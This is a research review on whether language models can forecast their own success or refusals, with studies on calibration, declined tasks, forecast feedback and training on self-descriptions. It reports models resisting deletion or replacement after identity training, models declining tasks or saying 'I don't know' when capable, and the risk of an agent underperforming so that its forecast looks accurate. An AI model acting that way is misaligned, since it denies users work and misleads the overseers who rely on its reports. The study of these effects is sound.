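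On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Their forecasts seem to have reflected how the task looked rather than which model would attempt it. On another task, their forecasts differed in the right direction. GLM-5.2 forecast 96 percent and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen forecast 18 percent and succeeded once.

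In the newest study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, which left 87.

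| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model settled nine conjectures with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but its forecasts implied that it would settle about 54. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.09 that a constant forecast of 10 percent would have scored. The AUROC was 0.71, so the forecasts were much more useful for choosing which conjecture to try first than as probabilities.

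Khaitan and colleagues didn't fix how much work the copies did on each conjecture. If the copies worked longer on the conjectures they rated as promising, the forecasts helped cause the ranking they predicted.

### Tasks that the agent declines

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra kept only conjectures that it rated at 50 percent or more, so nobody knows how it would have done on the others. Similarly, the record of any agent that chooses its own work doesn't show how it would have done on the work it passed over.

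Suppose an agent considers 1,000 tasks. It forecasts an 80 percent chance of success on 400 of them, 60 percent on 200 and 20 percent on 400, and it declines any task below 50 percent. It succeeds on 320 of the tasks it forecast at 80 percent and 120 of those at 60 percent, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the 600 tasks it attempted.

The record has no results for the 400 tasks the model declined. The model might have succeeded on 80 of them, as forecast, in which case declining avoided 320 failures. Or it might have succeeded on 280 (70 percent), in which case it was wrong to decline most of them.

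| Successes if it had tried the declined tasks | ECE on attempted tasks | ECE on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 280 of 400 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 400 of 400 | 0 | 0.32 |

More data of the same kind, even a million attempted tasks, wouldn't make the three rows easier to tell apart. The agent can't learn the difference from its own experience either. In the contract experiment, a model that declined a contract never found out whether it could have done the work. It could learn from its failures to be less confident, but it couldn't learn that it had been too cautious. Barkan and colleagues could still score the forecasts on declined contracts, because they knew in advance which problems each model could solve.

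An agent's choices about what to decline are worth checking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 frontier models on 263 pairs of similar tasks, one the agent should carry out and one it should not. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and being good at completing tasks didn't make a model much better at stopping when it should.

An operator without such an answer key can have the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it declined. In the example, 40 of the 400 would be enough to distinguish the first two cases, since the agent should succeed on about 8 if its forecasts are right and about 28 if its true success rate is 70 percent. Where failure could do damage, the operator can run these attempts on a copy of the system. The agent also must not see its forecast before it starts. Otherwise it might read "20 percent," try less hard, and fail more often as a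 result, which would make the forecast look accurate.

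## How a language model's self-forecast changes what it does

Researchers mostly don't know whether an agent tries less hard after reading a forecast of "20 percent", because most experiments on self-prediction compare forecasts with outcomes and don't vary the forecast. There is better evidence on the effects of things similar to forecasts, such as a model's earlier answers, its internal confidence, and the descriptions of itself that it learned in training.

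### An earlier answer in the context

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested how a model's answer to one question changes its answer to the next, using 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as foods, animals and activities. Each conversation contained one question ("Is chess a sport?"), an answer that Armstrong inserted as if the model had given it, and a second question about the same subject ("Is chess physically demanding?"). The two versions of each conversation differed only in the inserted token, Yes or No, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer.

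Armstrong measured the difference in log-odds:

shift = ln(P(Yes)/P(No)) after an inserted Yes − ln(P(Yes)/P(No)) after an inserted No.

If the model says Yes to the second question 60 percent of the time after a Yes and 40 percent after a No, the shift is 0.81. In 21 of the models, the inserted answer changed the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the change was 71 points.

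In 15 of the 19 models with instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), an inserted Yes made a second Yes less likely for more than half of the question pairs. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since someone who says that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the direction of the effect also depended on system prompt instructions unrelated to the content of the questions. An inserted Yes made a second Yes more likely for 12 percent of pairs when one version of Qwen3-4B was prompted to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and for 81 percent when it was prompted to be a helpful assistant.

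Much of the effect seems to pass through one direction in the model's activations. Armstrong found this direction by subtracting the activations after a No from those after a Yes and looking for what the differences shared across topics. Holding the activations along this direction at their average value in a band of layers left at most 17 percent of the effect in any model. Doing the same to a random direction left at least 75 percent in the instruction-tuned models.

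Using this method to block the influence of a forecast left in the context would cause problematic side effects in some models. Even with the version that did the least damage to general ability, Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer as before to only 60 percent of questions asked on their own. The direction evidently carries part of the model's general tendency to say yes, along with the influence of its earlier answer.

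All of these are yes/no judgments about the world, not forecasts, and the models didn't choose their first answers. The results make it plausible that putting "I will refuse" in a model's context would change how often it refuses, but they don't show by how much or in which direction. They also suggest that the response function g(p), the probability of the act after a forecast of p, may need remeasuring whenever the system prompt changes.

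### Confidence that drives abstention

A model can also act on an estimate that it never writes down. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. The models first had to answer every question, and the researchers used the probability each model gave its chosen answer, after a standard correction, as its confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

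GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. Its confidence from the first round predicted which ones far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. When its confidence was 10 points higher, the model was about 12 points less likely to abstain, and it abstained half the time at about 77 percent confidence.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 on which it preferred an answer only slightly or not at all. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations on 500 other questions, it abstained on 66.5 percent of them and got 59.2 percent of the rest right. When they added the difference, it abstained on 7.0 percent and got 53.7 percent of the rest right.

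This is strong evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the signal is confidence in the answer, because the two sets of questions also differed in how likely the model was to abstain. The added activity may therefore have partly influenced the decision to abstain directly. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, but this is close to restating that the model abstained less.

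The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence in a separate pass. These statements helped predict abstention too, even after controlling for the probability of the answer. They can't have caused it, because the model didn't see them when it decided whether to abstain. The statement and the decision presumably draw on the same internal signal. Similarly, a common cause may make refusals more frequent after high refusal forecasts, even if g is flat.

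In a final test, the researchers told the models to judge their chance of being right silently and to answer only if it was above a threshold. An instruction like this makes the result depend directly on the model's forecast of success. Suppose the threshold is 70 percent and a model would answer a question correctly 60 percent of the time. It estimates 60 percent, abstains and never gives the correct answer. Its estimate is right about what would happen if it answered, but 60 points too high as a forecast of whether it will give the correct answer.

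### Asking for a number and reading one

Asking a model for a forecast may change its behavior, whatever forecast it gives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested this with 30 models on eight classification tasks by removing only the instruction to report confidence from the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.367 with the instruction and 0.370 without it, and the base models (those without instruction tuning) scored 0.405 both times.

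Asking the base models to state their confidence slightly changed their internal probabilities. They gave their chosen answers an average probability of 62 percent without the request and 57 or 60 percent with it, depending on the prompt. The models wrote their confidence after the answer, so the number could not influence the answer. The result suggests that the request itself has little effect, but it doesn't show what happens when a model reads its forecast before it acts.

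Asking a model a question can have large effects on its activations that don't show up in its accuracy. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked signals in the activations of eight models that corresponded to states such as being happy or bored. When they asked a model to rate its happiness from 0 to 9, the matching signal typically moved by about three standard deviations from its value when the conversation continued without a question. Asking about the length of the model's last reply moved it just as far. These signals concern mood, and the researchers removed each question before the conversation continued, so they didn't test whether the disturbance changes later behavior. Still, an experiment on forecasts should include a comparison question that doesn't ask for a forecast, to separate the effect of forecasting from the effect of being interrupted.

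### Setting the forecast by hand

None of these experiments gives a model a forecast of its own next act and varies the number. Armstrong's method of changing a single token in the model's earlier turn could be adapted to do that for refusals:

1. Choose requests that the model refuses between about 30 and 70 percent of the time when it has made no forecast. A request that it always refuses leaves no room for the rate to rise.
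2. Insert the sentence "I have a 10 percent chance of refusing the next request" into the model's own earlier turn, then send the request.
3. Repeat this with 20, 30 and so on up to 90 percent, changing nothing else.
4. Collect 400 replies at each value and count the refusals.
5. Run the whole series again with the same numbers in a sentence about the chance of rain.

With 400 replies, the standard error of each refusal rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. If g is roughly a straight line, the standard error of its slope estimated from the nine rates is about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a fairly weak effect. The rain sentences show whether the model is reacting to a forecast about itself or to any large number nearby.

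Suppose a model refuses 35 percent of the time after seeing a forecast of 10 percent, and 55 percent of the time after seeing a forecast of 90 percent. If the relationship is linear, the refusal rate after a forecast p is g(p) = 0.325 + 0.25p, and the fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting rate, is about 43 percent. If the model refuses 40 percent of the time without seeing a forecast, a sealed forecast of 40 percent is correct. Showing the model that forecast would raise the rate to 42.5 percent, making the forecast 2.5 points too low. Forecasts that are well calibrated when sealed would therefore stay nearly as well calibrated when shown, but they might not if the slope were steep, and the operator would then have to look for the fixed point.

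An inserted number may affect a model differently from one that it wrote itself. A second experiment could let the model make its own forecast, then randomly either keep that forecast in the context or replace it with a neutral exchange of similar length. Because the choice is random, any difference in refusal rates between the two groups comes from the forecast being visible. This experiment tests only the values that the model happens to forecast, while the first covers the whole range.

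### Training a model on its own record

Training changes the weights that produce all of a model's later behavior, whereas a forecast in the context lasts only until the conversation ends. Blandfort and Pawar measured the effect of such training by fine-tuning four open-weight models on records of how each had behaved.

The behavior to be predicted was a leaning toward "yes". The questions came from test sets about particular behaviors and opinions, where "yes" expresses the behavior in some questions and "no" does in others. If a model affirms a behavior 70 percent of the time when that means answering "yes", but only 45 percent of the time when it means answering "no", its gap is 25 points. These gaps differ greatly from one model to the next, so a model can't predict its own from general knowledge about AI.

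In the training examples, each model saw several questions of one kind and was asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct completion was its own measured rate, such as 83. The examples contained no answers to the questions. After one round of this training, the researchers measured the models' behavior again on 40 categories that they had held back from training.

| Model | Correlation of self-predictions with own gap before training | With new gap after training | With old gap after training | Average change in the gap |
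|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.117 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.042 |

The last column shows behavioral drift, the change in a model's behavior that comes from training it to predict that behavior. In Llama, the gap moved by an average of 27 percentage points, although the model was trained only to state numbers.

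Drift matters because the training record describes the model as it was before training, so a model that learns the record perfectly describes its predecessor. Gemma's behavior moved by only about 5 points, so a description of the old Gemma was still nearly true of the new one. Blandfort and Pawar say that Gemma almost reached a fixed point in one round, and that Llama, which drifted the most, partly described the model it used to be.

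Llama's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behavior than with its old behavior, so it doesn't fit the description of a model predicting its former behavior very well. Qwen is a clearer case. However, correlation can miss the error that drift causes. If training lowered every gap by 27 points, the old gaps would still correlate perfectly with the new ones, but every forecast based on the old gaps would be 27 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar also argue that drift determines how close a model gets to a fixed point. That is hard to establish with four models, and DeepSeek drifted least but still had the least accurate predictions after training.

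Training also made some behavior more ordinary, and so easier for anyone to predict. On a separate test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22. But a predictor that used only other models' average behavior also improved, by 0.13, because Llama behaved more like them after training. For Gemma the gains were 0.41 and 0.12, so more of its improvement was specific to its self-reports.

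### What further rounds would need

After measuring the new behavior, one can train on the new record and repeat. Blandfort and Pawar report only one round, but their formulation allows more, with each round starting from the original model. Let F(b) be the behavior of the original model after training on a record b. A record b is a fixed point if F(b) = b, meaning that it accurately describes the model trained on it.

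Like repeated correction of a forecast, the rounds converge if the response is weak enough, here if changing the record by some amount changes the resulting behavior by at most c times as much, with c below 1. The distance to the fixed point after the first round is then at most

drift × c/(1 − c).

If c is 0.5, Llama's behavior after one round could still be 27 points from its fixed point, and Gemma's about 5.

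A single round is enough to measure the drift but not c, and a large drift may be harmless. If training shifts Llama's behavior by the same 27 points whatever numbers the record contains, as a side effect of learning to answer in a new format, then c is 0. A second round, with the new behavior as the record, would produce the same behavior again and an accurate description of it. But if a model starts saying yes more often because it has learned that it says yes often, c could be close to 1 or above it, and the rounds might converge slowly or not at all. A developer could estimate c by training a second copy on a record with every rate raised by 10 points and measuring how much its behavior differs from the first copy's.

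Convergence would also require the random variation between training runs to be small, because otherwise the behavior being predicted would keep changing. The model also has to learn the record of its behavior. DeepSeek's behavior barely changed, so its old record was still nearly correct, but its predictions were much less accurate than that record.

### Trained descriptions that change behavior

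Blandfort and Pawar trained models on true statements about the models. In two studies from October 2026, researchers trained models on self-descriptions the researchers had invented, and the models' behavior moved toward those descriptions.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, taught five open-weight models different accounts of what "I" refers to. Separate versions of each model learned that "I" refers to its weights, the process currently running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues, from which the researchers had removed any statement of what the model wants, values or intends to do.

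The models then received proposals to end one of these things while keeping the others. The versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process and 8 points for those that identified with the goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became more willing to let go of things they hadn't learned to identify with. The versions that identified with their weights approved their own replacement 74 percent of the time when an identical copy would continue elsewhere, compared with 18 percent when the replacement was an unrelated model.

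The models chose between labeled options in imagined situations, so these results show only their stated choices. The training data also nearly supplied the conclusion, because it included statements about what would end the model, although none of them described ending as bad. A developer who trains a model to describe itself accurately could change its choices in a similar way without including any instruction in the training data.

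The second study bears more directly on forecasts of success. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being capable or incapable. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the "capable" ones to reply "I don't know" to factual questions they had answered correctly. The researchers had predicted this result, and it held in all five sets of models they tested.

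A model's pessimistic description of itself can come true even if the model has lost no knowledge. If a model learns to say that it will probably fail and then stops answering, its record will match that description. An evaluator who scored only the accuracy of the model's forecasts could mistake this for good self-knowledge. To tell the difference, the evaluator would have to make the model answer anyway, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their first round.

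The effect doesn't depend on the word "I". When Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions as the thoughts of a person named Sam, Llama 3.1 8B's choices on an untrained part of a questionnaire still shifted toward the belief by 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 when the reactions were the model's own replies. The models' judgments of other people also changed. Rewriting a behavioral record in the third person might therefore reduce drift, but probably wouldn't remove it.

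### When people predict themselves

Blandfort and Pawar's analysis of how self-predictions can fail assumes that asking a model about its behavior doesn't change the behavior. As a reason to doubt this, they mention an effect psychologists have studied in people since 1980, when Steven Sherman described "self-erasing" errors of prediction. Suppose 10 percent of people would volunteer for a charity if simply asked, but 50 percent predict that they would. If making the prediction raises the rate to 30 percent, the error shrinks by half, from 40 points to 20.

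*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of the question–behavior effect. In one typical study, 26 percent of students who had answered a question about their intention to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 percent of those who had not. The average effect across the tests was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 20 percent to about 28 percent. The effect was larger for socially desirable behavior, for easy behavior and among students.

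The true effect is probably smaller. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, point out that the meta-analysis included studies that didn't assign people to groups at random and lacked a standard assessment of bias. Journals may also have published positive results more readily. An earlier review by the three and two other colleagues found an average effect of only 0.09 on health behavior in 33 randomized studies, which would raise a rate of 20 percent to about 23 percent. Two large trials, on cancer screening and organ donation, found no effect. Rodrigues and colleagues want future trials to compare questions with plain reminders, since a question about screening also reminds people that screening exists.

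Even a well-established effect of this kind wouldn't reveal people's response functions. The studies compare people who were asked with people who weren't, so they don't show whether the same person would act differently after saying "70 percent" than after saying "30 percent".

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for how predicting one's own behavior changes it, but Wood and colleagues found little support for any of them. Some could apply to language models better than others.

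Sherman suggested that predicting an act makes people imagine it, and that they reuse the imagined script when they act. A language model could similarly reuse the reasons given with its forecast, because it would read them again before acting, though a forecast that was only a number would give it much less to reuse. Okcu and colleagues' agent usually followed reasoning taken from a different situation, which makes this kind of reuse fairly plausible.

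Another proposal is that the question brings a person's attitude to mind, which makes the person more likely to act on it. A forecasting question could likewise put a model's rules about refusing into the context just before the request. This would push the behavior toward the rules whatever number the model gave, shifting the whole response function up or down without giving it a slope.

According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people act as they predicted to avoid the discomfort of falling short of their standards. Nothing in the experiments on language models requires this explanation. A model may keep to its earlier statements because people in its training text usually do, and Armstrong's results show that an earlier answer can matter even when nobody asks for consistency. Another theory is that people mistake the ease of imagining an act for a sign that they will do it. This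 has no obvious counterpart in a model that reads its forecast as text.

Some studies have found that asking people about their future behavior can still affect it up to a year later. A forecast can't have such a delayed effect on a language model unless it stays in the model's context, in a stored memory or in its training data. Researchers can't make a person forget a forecast, so they have to compare different groups of people. With a language model, they can delete the forecast and give the same model the same request again.
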